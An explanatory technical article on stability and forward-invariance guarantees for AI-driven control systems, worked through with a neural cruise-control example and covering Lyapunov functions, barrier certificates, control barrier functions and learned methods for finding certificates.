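# Control-theoretic stability as a safety guarantee for AI-driven systems, and how it differs from invariance

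## The feedback loop and what a guarantee says about it

Control theory is the branch of engineering and applied mathematics that studies how to make machines and processes behave as intended by measuring what they do and adjusting their inputs in response. Thermostats and autopilots both work this way. Two of its guarantees bear directly on safety. A stability guarantee is a proof that a system stays near a desired operating point and returns to it after a disturbance. An invariance guarantee is a proof that a system never leaves a chosen set of states. Control engineers have long relied on both, and researchers are now trying to extend them to machines that rely partly on neural networks.

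Both words have other meanings in machine learning that do not apply here. "Invariance" can mean that a network's output does not change when its input image is shifted or rotated, and "stability" can mean that a training run progresses smoothly.

### A car that follows another car

Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's throttle and brakes to follow the vehicle ahead at a suitable distance. The National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists it among safety-critical systems, alongside flight control and reactor shutdown. The system is also simple enough to work through by hand.

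Suppose the car ahead drives at a constant speed on a straight road, and the car behind should keep a gap of 5 metres. That gap would be dangerously short on a motorway, but it keeps the numbers small. Let e be the gap minus 5, in metres, so that e is positive when the follower is too far back and negative when it is too close. Let v be the leader's speed minus the follower's, in metres per second. This is the rate at which the gap changes, so v is negative when the follower is closing in.

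The pair (e, v) is the *state* of this system, the list of numbers that, with the inputs, determines how the system evolves from now on. The gap alone is not enough. If two cars are both 12 metres behind their leaders, but one is catching up fast and the other is dropping back, their gaps will change very differently over the next few seconds.

A *controller*, which people in machine learning call a *policy*, is the rule that turns the measured state into an action. In this example the action is the follower's own acceleration, and the rule is

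own acceleration = 0.16e + 0.16v,

in metres per second squared. Each metre of excess gap adds 0.16 to the acceleration, and so does each metre per second at which the gap is opening. At a gap of 15 metres, closing at 2 metres per second, e is 10 and v is −2, so the car accelerates at 1.28. At a gap of exactly 5 metres, closing at 5 metres per second, the rule gives −0.8, which is gentle braking.

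This example assumes that the controller is a trained neural network whose output matches this formula. Real networks are more complicated. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), the write-up of a yearly friendly competition between verification tools, describes a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons each. It takes in the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the leader and the relative speed, and it outputs an acceleration command. That network can't be written as a short algebraic formula, but the same definitions apply to it.

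Acceleration changes the follower's speed, the speed changes the gap, and the new gap goes back into the controller. The car and its controller, taken together as one dynamical system, form the *closed loop*. Because the leader's speed is constant, v changes only through the follower's acceleration, and with the opposite sign: when the follower speeds up, the gap opens more slowly or shrinks faster. Writing a prime for the rate of change over time, the closed loop is

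e' = v,

v' = −0.16e − 0.16v.

The controller's formula has replaced the input in these two equations, so the state alone determines how the system evolves. Each starting pair (e, v) leads to a single path, called the *trajectory*, which we can plot as a curve with e on the horizontal axis and v on the vertical axis. At e = 10 and v = −2, for instance, the state is moving left at 2 units per second and down at 1.28.

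An *equilibrium* is a state that the closed loop stays in if it starts there. Setting both rates of change to zero finds any equilibria. The first equation then gives v = 0, and substituting this into the second gives e = 0. So this loop has exactly one equilibrium, a gap of 5 metres with the two speeds matched. Both cars may be doing 100 kilometres an hour at this equilibrium, while the gap between them stays constant.

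The *constraint set* is the collection of states that are acceptable at a given instant. The cars touch when the gap is zero, which is e = −5, so here the constraint set contains every state with e greater than −5, whatever the value of v. A system that is in the constraint set now may be unable to stay in it. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that a car approaching an obstacle may have touched nothing yet and still be going too fast to brake in time. This is why control engineers reason about whole trajectories.

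For the same reason, checking the network alone establishes little about how the whole system behaves. One can prove that the rule above brakes whenever the car is both too close and closing in, because e and v are then negative and so is 0.16e + 0.16v. That proof covers the network's inputs and outputs, but whether the braking is enough depends on the car, the gap and the speed, which are all outside the network. Sasaki and colleagues distinguish their own competition, which tests closed loops, from a sister competition that tests networks in isolation on this basis.

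### Where learning enters the loop

*Assured Autonomy*, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, defines a learning-enabled component as one whose behaviour depends on knowledge that it acquires and updates through a learning process. A system is learning-enabled if it contains at least one such component. The definition is deliberately broad, and the learned component can sit in different places in a feedback loop.

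The AI component can be the controller. Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which maps observed states to actions, by trial and error against a numerical reward. *One Stack, Diverse Vehicles* (2025) describes a cruise controller trained this way and checked against models of several different vehicles, since the same network may be used in cars with weaker brakes or slower engines. This training does not itself produce a proof of stability. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial by Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), tabulates the main families of methods with the closed-loop guarantees each one supports, and its entry for reinforcement learning without a model of the system is "none intrinsic".

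Learning can also supply the *model of the dynamics*, the equations that describe how the machine responds to its inputs. Engineers may know the basic physics of a car but not how a particular loaded van responds to the throttle on a wet hill. Schoellig and colleagues write such a model as a known part plus a correction fitted to recorded data. The designer then derives a controller from the fitted model by established methods, and the controller itself may contain no network. The designer must account for the error of the fit in the proof, usually as a bounded disturbance or a probability distribution.

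The remaining place is perception, where a network turns camera images into the numbers that the controller needs. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, study a cruise controller that gets its distance to the leader from an object detector called Yolo and its position in the lane from a network called LaneNet. Renaming one of their symbols, their closed loop reads

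next state = f(x, g(h(x, w))),

where x is the present state, w the weather and lighting, h the perception, g the controller and f the physics of the car. Everything except h, they observe, is a classical control problem, for which proofs of stability and invariance are available off the shelf. But h has no stated error bounds, and in rain and fog it can misjudge the distance to the car ahead or miss the car altogether. They collected 45 simulated scenarios in which the system with uncorrected perception violated its safety requirement. Correcting the perceived values at run time, before they reached the controller, preserved safety in 33 of them.

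Perception alone can alter a loop. Suppose the car that is meant to keep a 5-metre gap has a camera that overestimates every gap by one metre. The controller then receives e + 1 instead of e, so with matched speeds its acceleration is zero when e = −1. The equilibrium moves to a true gap of 4 metres, even though the control rule and the physics are unchanged. From here on, unless stated otherwise, the example assumes that only the controller is learned, measurements are exact, and the physics is known.

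### The three parts of a guarantee

A guarantee about a closed loop is a statement about a model M of that loop: for every starting state in a set X₀, the model's trajectory from that state has a property P. A single trajectory from X₀ without P refutes the guarantee, and if X₀ is a continuum, no number of successful test runs can establish it.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer illustrate the difference in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), which studies a neural network that drives a simulated car on a highway. They trained a network in a standard simulator, where it drove flawlessly. They then put its car behind one that made an emergency stop, and limited the network's car to the weakest braking that the written specification allowed. It crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, all from starting states in which a crash was avoidable. Cars in the training simulator very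 rarely braked hard, so good scores there were evidence only about traffic in which hard braking is rare.

A reader who meets a claim that some AI-driven machine is "provably safe" therefore has three things to look up: M, X₀ and P.

The equations of the 5-metre car assume that the leader never changes speed, that the sensors are exact, and that the car immediately delivers any acceleration the controller commands. At a gap of 105 metres, with speeds matched, the rule commands an acceleration of 16 metres per second squared, more than one and a half times the acceleration of gravity. No family car can produce that, so the model is believable only for moderate errors. The benchmark in Sasaki and colleagues is somewhat more realistic about machinery, because commanded acceleration takes effect with a lag of about half a second and air drag grows with the square of the speed.

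Prebet and colleagues found a mismatch between the model M and the machine. They proved that a car obeying a certain set of rules never collides, however long the trip, assuming that "brake" slows the car down. In the simulator's supplied configuration, "brake" instead lowered a target speed by one notch. A car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would, on braking, get a new target of 15 and speed up. The proof was correct, but it applied to the written specification, not to the simulator. They rightly add that in such a mismatch the model is not always the correct one.

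A guarantee can be strong or nearly meaningless depending on which starting states it covers. Some exclusions are unavoidable. Prebet and colleagues leave out every start from which a crash is already certain, because no controller could prevent it. Other exclusions reflect the limits of computation. In the cruise-control benchmark of Sasaki and colleagues, the follower starts 79 to 100 metres behind the leader at 30 to 30.2 metres per second, and the leader travels at 32 to 32.2. CORA, one of the competing tools, verified the benchmark in about three seconds. The result covers all of the infinitely many starting states within these narrow ranges, but it does not show whether a start at 60 metres is safe.

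"Safe" can mean quite different things. In that same benchmark, the leader suddenly slows, and the follower must keep at least 10 metres plus 1.4 times its own speed, which comes to 52 metres at 30 metres per second. That is far more demanding than avoiding a collision, but the requirement covers only five seconds, so a crash in the sixth would not violate it. Prebet and colleagues require less distance, but for all time. Kresse and colleagues allow either a limited or an unlimited horizon in their definition of certified safety. The tool computes a set that contains every state the loop can reach, and possibly some it cannot, then checks that this set does not overlap the unsafe states. A failed check does not prove that the controller is dangerous, because the overlap may contain only states the loop cannot reach.

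Other papers divide the same material differently. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) starts from the classical task of showing that a system satisfies a property, and adds an explicit description of the environment, which closes the loop in a control system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which proposes bringing such proofs to AI systems generally, uses a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, meaning whatever produces the assurance. Neither scheme lists starting states separately. In control they should be listed, because the same loop can satisfy a property from one starting state and violate it from another.

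### Three questions about the car

With M fixed as the two equations above, engineers can ask quite different things about the follower.

The system is stable if, when the car starts with some error in its gap or speed, e and v shrink towards zero, and if they stay small when they start small. The usual proof uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls along every trajectory.

Whether the car ever hits the leader depends only on whether e stays above −5 at every instant, not on the equilibrium. A car that stops and lets the leader drive away passes this test, so Miao and colleagues add a separate requirement to rule out such solutions. This is a question of invariance, which is commonly proved with a barrier function, whose sign marks out a set that no trajectory can leave. According to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop,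 safety in control systems has historically meant invariance.

Some requirements concern the order and timing of what a system does. An engineer might require that whenever the gap drops below 3 metres, the car restores it to 4 within ten seconds and does not accelerate until the gap has begun to open. Neither stability ("settles") nor invariance ("never hits") expresses this. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens always, eventually or until something else happens, can express it. In one of Sasaki and colleagues' benchmarks, for example, a small robot must stay clear of an obstacle for six seconds and be inside a goal region when the six seconds are up.

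## Lyapunov stability and how it is proved

A stability guarantee has two parts, staying near the operating point and returning to it, and a system can have either without the other. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov precisely defined the first part in his 1892 doctoral thesis and gave a method of proof that engineers still use. Kellett (2015), in *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method*, credits a handful of later mathematicians, most of them Soviet, with the most useful refinements.

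### Staying close

For the car, the equilibrium is the state (0, 0), and we can measure a state's distance from it as √(e² + v²). This formula combines metres with metres per second, but rescaling either one would not change whether the equilibrium is stable.

An equilibrium is *Lyapunov stable* if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that every trajectory starting at a distance less than δ from it stays at a distance less than ε from it at all later times. The tolerance ε is given first, and however small it is, the engineer must then find a δ that meets this condition.

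Usually δ has to be smaller than ε. Suppose the car's gap is exactly right but is opening at 1 metre per second, so the starting distance is 1. The gap error grows to about 1.9 metres over the next three and a half seconds before it starts to shrink, so δ = 1 is too large for ε = 1. Lyapunov's method, described below, shows why a δ of 0.4 works.

The definition puts no limit on how small δ may be compared with ε. An equilibrium that requires δ to be a millionth of ε is still stable, even if no real machine could be started that precisely.

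### Coming back

An equilibrium is *attractive* if there is some δ > 0 such that every trajectory starting less than δ away from it converges to it. It is *asymptotically stable* if it is both Lyapunov stable and attractive.

A loop can be stable but not attractive. For example, a follower with acceleration 0.16e responds to the gap but not to the relative speed. If it starts 1 metre too far back with matched speeds, it will drift to 1 metre too close and back again indefinitely, taking about 16 seconds per cycle. Small errors stay small but never die out, as with a frictionless pendulum.

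Conversely, every trajectory can converge to the origin even though the origin is unstable, as in a planar system that R. E. Vinograd published in 1957. Some of its trajectories are loops that leave the origin, travel some distance away and return. A state on the outgoing part of such a loop can be arbitrarily close to the origin, but its trajectory still follows the rest of the loop. If ε is smaller than the loop's greatest distance from the origin, no δ satisfies the definition of stability.

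Espín Buendía and Jiménez Lopéz (2017), in *A topological classification of plane polynomial systems*, showed that for a broad class of systems in the plane these loops are the only possible cause: an equilibrium that attracts everything is stable exactly when there are none. They also gave an explicit polynomial example, apparently the first:

x' = −((1 + x²)y + x³)⁵,

y' = y²(y² + x³).

Linear systems such as the car's cannot behave like this, because for them convergence implies stability. For nonlinear systems, evidence that a machine "always recovers" does not establish how far it strays first, even after a tiny disturbance.

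Stability also makes convergence easier to prove. In *Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations*, Tan and Platzer (2021) derive a rule for proving convergence to a stable equilibrium. The proof only needs to show that the trajectory comes within any given distance of the equilibrium at some moment, because stability then keeps the trajectory nearby.

Asymptotic stability sets no deadline. The system x' = −x³ converges to zero from everywhere, but from x = 1 it needs about 50 units of time to reach 0.1 and about 5,000 to reach 0.01. *Exponential stability* rules out such slow returns. It requires positive constants α and β such that, for all starts close enough to the equilibrium,

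distance at time t ≤ α × (starting distance) × e^(−βt).

(The e on the right is the number 2.718…, not the gap error.) The constant β sets how fast the system returns, and α limits how much further it can deviate first.

### Local, global and in between

These definitions are local, since they only need to hold for some δ. The *region of attraction* is the full set of starting states from which the closed loop converges to the equilibrium. For x' = −x + x³, the region of attraction of the equilibrium at zero is the open interval (−1, 1). When |x| < 1, the linear term dominates and x converges to zero. The two terms cancel at x = ±1, and when |x| > 1 the cubic term dominates and x diverges.

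A stable equilibrium is *globally* asymptotically stable if its region of attraction is the whole state space. This cannot happen if the system has a second equilibrium, because a state that starts there never moves. A pendulum with friction has one equilibrium hanging down and another balanced upright, so the hanging position cannot be globally asymptotically stable, however much friction there is. Kellett also describes an intermediate notion, stability "in the large", which holds on a set fixed in advance.

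A guarantee needs a set of starting states X₀, but a purely local proof does not supply a usable one. It shows that stability holds in some neighbourhood of the equilibrium without giving its size, so the proof might cover gap errors of up to ten metres or of less than a millimetre. The car's equations are globally asymptotically stable, but a real car follows them only for moderate errors, so even a global proof does not cover large errors in the real car.

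### Lyapunov's direct method

The car's equations are simple enough to solve exactly, but most nonlinear equations aren't. Lyapunov's *direct method* is useful because it proves stability without solving the equations.

Choose a function V of the state that is continuously differentiable, zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. It can be a physical energy, but it doesn't have to be. By the chain rule, its rate of change along any trajectory of the car is

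V' = (∂V/∂e)·e' + (∂V/∂v)·v'.

The closed loop's equations give e' and v' in terms of the current state, so V' is a formula in e and v. Anyone can check its sign at each state without knowing where the trajectory goes next. If V' ≤ 0 near the equilibrium, V is a *Lyapunov function*, and the equilibrium is stable.

The proof starts with a circle of radius ε around the equilibrium, small enough that V' ≤ 0 inside it. V is continuous and positive on the circle, so its minimum there, m, is positive. V is zero at the centre, so by continuity it stays below m on some smaller disc of radius δ. A trajectory that starts in this disc has V below m, and V cannot increase while the trajectory is inside the circle. The trajectory therefore never reaches the circle, where V is at least m, and stays inside for ever.

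A trajectory that starts in a level set of V, the region where V ≤ c for some constant c, stays there, which is also why engineers use level sets as safe sets. Doll and Shames (2026) build their whole proof on level sets in *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*. They require one level set to be closed and bounded, then show that small enough level sets fit inside any neighbourhood of the equilibrium. Their proof does not rely on a trajectory crossing a circle, so it also covers systems whose state jumps, such as a car that changes gear, where the crossing argument would fail.

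If V' is strictly negative everywhere except at the equilibrium, trajectories also converge to the equilibrium. V keeps falling but can't go below zero, so it approaches a limit. If that limit were positive, the trajectory would stay in a region that excludes the equilibrium, where V falls at no less than some fixed rate. V would then eventually become negative, which is impossible, so the limit must be zero.

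Proving global stability also requires V to grow without limit as the state moves away from the equilibrium in any direction. Otherwise, the state might go to infinity even as V keeps decreasing.

### Two functions for the car

The car behaves like a weight on a spring with some friction, so its "energy" is a natural first try:

V = 0.08e² + 0.5v².

Here ∂V/∂e is 0.16e and ∂V/∂v is v. Substituting the closed loop's equations gives

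V' = 0.16e·v + v·(−0.16e − 0.16v) = −0.16v².

This is never positive, so the equilibrium is stable. The δ of 0.4 also comes from V. On a circle of radius ε, the smallest value of V is 0.08ε², and within a distance δ of the equilibrium, V stays below 0.5δ². These two values are equal when δ = 0.4ε.

But V' is zero whenever v is zero, even if the gap is badly wrong. For example, a car 10 metres too far back with matched speeds is losing no energy at that instant. This V therefore proves only stability on its own.

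*LaSalle's invariance principle* fills the gap. Nikolai Krasovskii published the general result in 1959, and Joseph LaSalle published it independently in 1960. Under the principle, every bounded trajectory converges to the largest set of whole trajectories contained in the states where V' = 0. For the car, V' = 0 means v = 0. A trajectory that keeps v at zero must also have v' = 0, and since v' is then −0.16e, e must be zero too. The set therefore contains only the equilibrium, and every trajectory converges to it. The principle requires equations that don't change with time, so it would not directly cover a car whose brakes fade on a long descent.

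A better choice of V makes this detour unnecessary. Tan and Platzer analyse a pendulum with friction, which for small swings obeys the same equations as the car. With the car's numbers, their function is

V = 0.08e² + ((0.16e + v)² + v²)/4,

and its derivative works out as

V' = −0.08(0.16e² + v²).

V' is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium, so the system converges to it. The function also gives a bound on the speed of convergence. Since V' ≤ −0.12V, the distance from equilibrium at time t is at most 2.5e^(−0.06t) times the starting distance. The proven decay rate of 0.06 is slightly slower than the exact solution's rate of 0.08. This method gives no rate for the energy function, because in some states the energy isn't falling.

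A reasonable-looking function can fail to prove stability even when the system is stable. For the car, the squared distance e² + v² has derivative 1.68ev − 0.32v², which is positive at e = v = 1. The car is still stable, but a Lyapunov proof needs a different function.

### A function exists, but which?

Mathematicians asked early on whether every stable system has a Lyapunov function. Theorems that prove one exists are called *converse theorems*, and Kellett reports that they had largely settled the question for ordinary differential equations by the end of the 1950s. If the equations are reasonably smooth and the equilibrium is asymptotically stable, a Lyapunov function with strictly negative derivative exists.

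The proofs that a Lyapunov function exists are little help in finding one. A typical proof defines V at a state as the squared distance from the equilibrium, added up over the whole future trajectory from that state. Writing down this V requires knowing the trajectories, which Lyapunov's method was meant to make unnecessary.

Nor does a simple system guarantee a simple V. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, disproved a conjecture that certain polynomial systems always have polynomial Lyapunov functions. In their counterexample the state circles the origin, moving outwards on some bearings and inwards on others, with the inward motion winning on average. In polar coordinates it reads

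r' = r³(−1 + 5 cos 2θ), θ' = r².

The Lyapunov function r²·exp(−5 sin 2θ) proves that the system is globally asymptotically stable. Its value is about 22,000 times larger at (1, −1) than at (1, 1), although both points are the same distance from the origin. No polynomial can serve as a Lyapunov function for this system, but a ratio of polynomials can.

No algorithm can decide, for every polynomial system, whether an equilibrium is stable. The mathematician Vladimir Arnold raised the question in the 1970s and came to believe that no such algorithm exists. Korda (2026) proved this with the help of AI systems in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*. For each input to a simple model of a computer, Korda constructs a polynomial system that is Lyapunov stable exactly when the computer eventually halts on that input. Since no algorithm can decide halting in general, none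 can decide stability. The result already holds for systems with five state variables.

A month later, Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, extended this to global asymptotic stability for systems in which every term is cubic and the number of variables is large enough. They also explain that a systematic search through increasingly complicated certificates will eventually find one if such a system is stable, but may run forever if it isn't, and there is no general rule for when to give up.

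These theorems rule out a method that works on every polynomial system, whether a person, a program or a neural network carries it out. They don't prevent success on particular systems, and an engineer can often design the controller so that the system belongs to an easier class.

### Ways of finding one

The easiest class is the linear one. Write the closed loop as x' = Ax, where x is the state as a column and A is a matrix of constants. Pick any symmetric positive definite matrix Q (one for which xᵀQx is positive whenever x isn't zero) and solve

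AᵀP + PA = −Q

for P. As Lyapunov himself proved, a positive definite solution P exists if and only if the equilibrium is asymptotically stable, and V = xᵀPx is then a Lyapunov function. For the car, with Q the identity matrix, this amounts to three linear equations in three unknowns. The answer is

V = 4.125e² + 6.25ev + 22.66v² (the last coefficient rounded),

with V' = −(e² + v²). This is exactly the sum over the future from the converse theorem, obtained by algebra without any trajectories.

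Many nonlinear systems are close to linear near the equilibrium, and the linear approximation is then usually enough to determine local stability. It is inconclusive in borderline cases, and it does not show how far the region of attraction extends.

The standard tool for polynomial systems is *sum-of-squares programming*. It is hard to decide whether a general polynomial is ever negative, but a polynomial that can be written as a sum of squares never is. The software searches for coefficients that make both V minus a small positive margin and −V' sums of squares, which is a convex optimisation problem with good algorithms. The car's second function is already written in this form. The method's memory and computing needs grow rapidly as variables are added, and it cannot succeed where no polynomial V exists. A neural-network controller usually makes the closed loop neither linear nor polynomial,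 so researchers have developed other techniques for that case, including training a second network to serve as V.

Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to read a system's equations and write down a formula for V. No large stock of solved examples exists, so they made training data by working backwards. They picked a random V, built equations that move the state downhill on V, added random motion along its level sets, which leaves V unchanged, and simplified the result to hide how it was built.

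On polynomial systems that existing sum-of-squares software can solve, their best model found a valid function for 84 per cent. They also gave 75 of these problems to 25 first-year master's students in mathematics, three each with half an hour to work, and the students solved 9.33 per cent. The more interesting test used random systems with no known answer, after removing those with an obvious instability. It gave these success rates:

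| Random systems | Sum-of-squares tool | Best earlier AI tool | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, 2 or 3 equations | 1.1% | 4.3% | 11.8% |
| Polynomial, 2 to 5 equations | 0.7% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| Non-polynomial, 2 or 3 equations | cannot be applied | 3.5% | 12.7% |

These percentages are hard to interpret on their own, because many of the random systems may be unstable and so have no Lyapunov function, which leaves the highest possible score unknown. The comparison with the earlier AI tools is also a little unfair, as Alfarano and colleagues acknowledge, because those tools look for functions that are valid only near the equilibrium. The margin over the sum-of-squares tool is more informative, and so is the difference in speed. The sum-of-squares tool took more than 15 minutes on average for a random polynomial system, while the transformer took 14 seconds to produce 50 guesses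 and have them checked.

Such a model can be used in a safety argument because its output is checked. A proposed V can come from any source, even a network that is wrong nine times out of ten, provided that a separate program verifies the conditions on V and V'. Alfarano and colleagues used sum-of-squares proofs for the polynomial systems. For the others, they used a numerical check, backed by a solver that guarantees the conditions only within a chosen ball around the equilibrium, so the claim that those functions are global is weaker.

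Two later methods change how the search works. *A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery* (2026) classes the transformer's method as a local search and replaces it with global optimisation over possible formulas, using sampled trajectories as data. In *SLyM*, Fu, Li and You (2026) use a large language model to propose only the form of V and convex optimisation to find the coefficients, since language models are poorly suited to producing precise numbers. For the car, the model would only have to suggest "a quadratic with a cross term", and the optimiser would supply numbers such as 4.125 and 6.25. SLyM beat the neural, sum-of-squares and generative methods they compared it with on all their benchmarks.

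### Proofs that a computer checks

Even when V is correct, the stability argument built on it can contain mistakes. To address this, Tan and Platzer wrote the definition of stability itself in a formal logic and proved stability in the theorem prover KeYmaera X. Other tools often check only the inequalities for V and V', so the user must know which inequalities imply which kind of stability, and the variants differ in small ways that are easy to get wrong.

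In 2026 this work spread to Lean, a proof assistant. Doll and Shames's library contains a Lyapunov theorem that covers single equilibria and whole sets, in continuous or discrete time. To their knowledge, it is the first formalisation of stability theory in Lean, though two other researchers proved LaSalle's principle in Coq, another proof assistant, in 2017. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) cites two more Lean libraries for control theory from the same year. Liu and Fitzsimmons's counterexample and the main undecidability theorems of Korda and of Shevchenko and colleagues also have Lean proofs.

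Lean's small core program rechecks every step of a proof, so nobody has to trust a numerical solver's rounding or a human reader's algebra. Doll and Shames warn, however, that Lean checks theorems and not definitions. If someone misstates the definition of stability, for instance by swapping the order of ε and δ, Lean will still certify a proof of the wrong property.

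## Forward invariance and how it is proved

A set S of states is *forward invariant* if every trajectory that starts in S stays in S at all later times. Unlike Lyapunov's definitions, invariance doesn't require an equilibrium, so the state may circle or drift inside S forever without settling. Any sublevel set of a Lyapunov function is forward invariant, and so is any single equilibrium.

Forward invariance is a property of a closed loop, so it presupposes a controller. Before choosing one, an engineer needs to know whether any controller could make the set forward invariant. A set is *control invariant* if, from every state in it, the machine has actions available that keep the state in the set forever. Control invariance depends on the machine's brakes and engine, not on the control rule.

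### The constraint set is not the safe set

In the cruise-control example, the constraint set contains every state with a positive gap. Suppose the gap is 8 metres, the follower is closing at 6 metres per second, and its brakes can deliver at most 2 metres per second squared. The leader's speed is constant, so with deceleration b the follower needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop closing in, which is 36/4 = 9 metres, one more than the gap. Even if the follower brakes fully straight away, it hits the leader after two seconds, still closing at 2 metres per second. Under the learned rule 0.16e + 0.16v, it starts by braking at only 0.48 metres per second squared and hits the leader sooner, after about a second and a half.

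The crash is already certain while the cars are still 8 metres apart, so the constraint set is not control invariant and the safe set must be smaller. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) draws the same distinction for learned policies, where the largest feasible set lies strictly inside the set of states that satisfy the constraints.

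Often an engineer only needs to show that trajectories from one particular set of starts avoid one particular set of bad states. Maghenem and Sanfelice (2019), in *Characterization of Safety and Conditional Invariance for Nonlinear Systems*, use an older name for this, conditional invariance, and illustrate it with the system

x₁' = −10x₂, x₂' = x₁.

In this example, trajectories are ellipses around the origin, about three times as wide as they are tall. Those that start within a distance of 1 from the origin never rise above the line x₂ = 2. Neither the disc of starting states nor the region below the line is invariant, because trajectories leave the disc sideways and the large ones cross the line. The proof instead uses the ellipse x₁²/10 + x₂² ≤ 1, which contains the disc, lies below the line, and has no trajectories leaving it. The methods below are mostly ways of finding such a set.

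### Nagumo's condition

Checking invariance directly from the definition would require following infinitely many trajectories. In 1942, Mitio Nagumo published a condition that involves only the boundary of the set. *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024) provides an English version of his German paper.

The set is described by a function h of the state that is positive inside, zero on the boundary and negative outside. By the modern form of Nagumo's theorem, the set is forward invariant if and only if h' ≥ 0 at every state where h = 0. A trajectory can leave only by crossing the boundary, and this condition means that the motion there never points outwards.

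The theorem has two further requirements. One is that the gradient of h must not vanish on the boundary. For example, the set x ≥ 0 can be described by h = x³, whose gradient is zero at the boundary x = 0. If the state moves left at constant speed, x' = −1, then h' = −3x². This is zero at x = 0, so the condition holds even though the state leaves the set. With h = x, h' = −1 and the condition correctly fails.

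The other condition is that each starting state must have only one trajectory. Under the equation x' = 2√|x|, a state at x = 0 can stay there forever, but it can also follow x = t², which leaves the set x ≤ 0 even though the velocity at the boundary is zero. Nagumo's first theorem therefore guarantees only that some solution stays in the set. A later theorem in the paper covers every solution by limiting how sharply the velocity may change near the set. Controllers whose output has a bounded slope normally meet this requirement, but controllers that switch abruptly may not.

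For the car, the obvious choice is h = gap, which gives h' = v. On the boundary, where the gap is zero, v is negative for any car that is still closing in, so the condition fails. No controller can fix this, because the acceleration doesn't appear in h'. A usable h must also depend on the speed.

### Barrier certificates

According to the survey by Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), *Control Barrier Functions*, other mathematicians rediscovered Nagumo's condition around 1970, and researchers in software and systems verification apparently did so again in the 2000s. The later rediscovery came from Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*. Hybrid systems combine continuous motion with discrete switches, such as gear changes. For the continuous part, a *barrier certificate* is a function B of the state with three properties:

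- B ≤ 0 on every starting state,
- B > 0 on every unsafe state,
- B' ≤ 0 everywhere.

If B never increases along a trajectory, it cannot go from a non-positive value to a positive one, so no trajectory from the starting set reaches an unsafe state. In the ellipse example, B = x₁²/10 + x₂² − 1 works, and B' is exactly zero.

Proving invariance with B does not require computing the set of reachable states, which is the method used by the verification tools in the cruise-control competition. The Caltech thesis *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification* shows that, for polynomial systems, the search for B is a convex problem that sum-of-squares software can handle.

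The third property is stricter than safety requires. If B never increases anywhere, then every sublevel set of B is invariant, including those far from danger. A car with a 200-metre gap could not use any of its margin, although it has plenty to spare.

### Control barrier functions

Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, relaxed the condition inside the set. With h positive inside, as before, they require

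h' ≥ −α(h),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. On the boundary this reduces to Nagumo's condition. Inside, h may fall, quickly where it is large and ever more slowly as it approaches zero.

The simplest choice is α(h) = γh with γ > 0. The inequality then implies h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−γt), so a state that starts inside the set can approach the boundary but not reach it in finite time. When the margin h is 50 metres, it can shrink by at most 5 metres per second if γ = 0.1 per second, and by at most 50 metres per second if γ = 1 per second. Both values prove the same set invariant, but the choice of α affects how early and how gently the machine starts to slow its approach to the boundary. If an error has pushed the state outside the set, −α(h) is positive and the inequality forces h to rise, so the set also attracts nearby states.

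A *control barrier function* (CBF) is a function h for which at least one available action satisfies the inequality at each state. Any sufficiently smooth controller whose actions always satisfy it makes the set forward invariant.

For a closed and bounded set, the relaxed condition excludes nothing. Ames and colleagues proved that if such a set is invariant and contains no isolated pieces of boundary, its h satisfies the inequality for some α. Unbounded sets can behave differently. Their counterexample is the region above the parabola x₂ = x₁², with h = x₂ − x₁², under

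x₁' = −x₂/2, x₂' = 1 − x₁³.

On the parabola, h' = 1, so the region is invariant. But along the curve where h equals some positive r, h' = 1 + r·x₁, which decreases without limit as x₁ goes to minus infinity, so no α can bound it from below. Mestres and Cortés (2024), in *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability*, found that a different h for the same unbounded set may work when the first fails, and gave fairly general conditions under which such an h exists.

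A second gap they describe matters more for engineering. A CBF only guarantees that a suitable action exists at each state, and the suitable actions may form two separate groups. In one of their examples, any safe controller has to jump from one group to the other, so no continuous safe controller exists. That example depends on the action entering the equations nonlinearly, so the problem doesn't arise for the car, where acceleration enters linearly.

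### A barrier from braking distance

The stopping calculation for the 8-metre gap already contains the right function. With b the strongest braking available,

h = gap − v²/(2b) when the car is closing in (v < 0),

h = gap otherwise.

This is the smallest gap that would occur if the car braked fully from now until the speeds matched. With a gap of 8 metres and a closing speed of 6 metres per second, it is −1 metre.

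To check the CBF condition, let a be the follower's own acceleration, so that v' = −a. While the car is closing in,

h' = v − v·v'/b = v(1 + a/b).

Full braking means a = −b, which gives h' = 0: the car is using exactly the braking distance it had set aside. Since v is negative, anything gentler makes h fall. Putting this into h' ≥ −γh and solving for a gives

a ≤ b(γh/|v| − 1).

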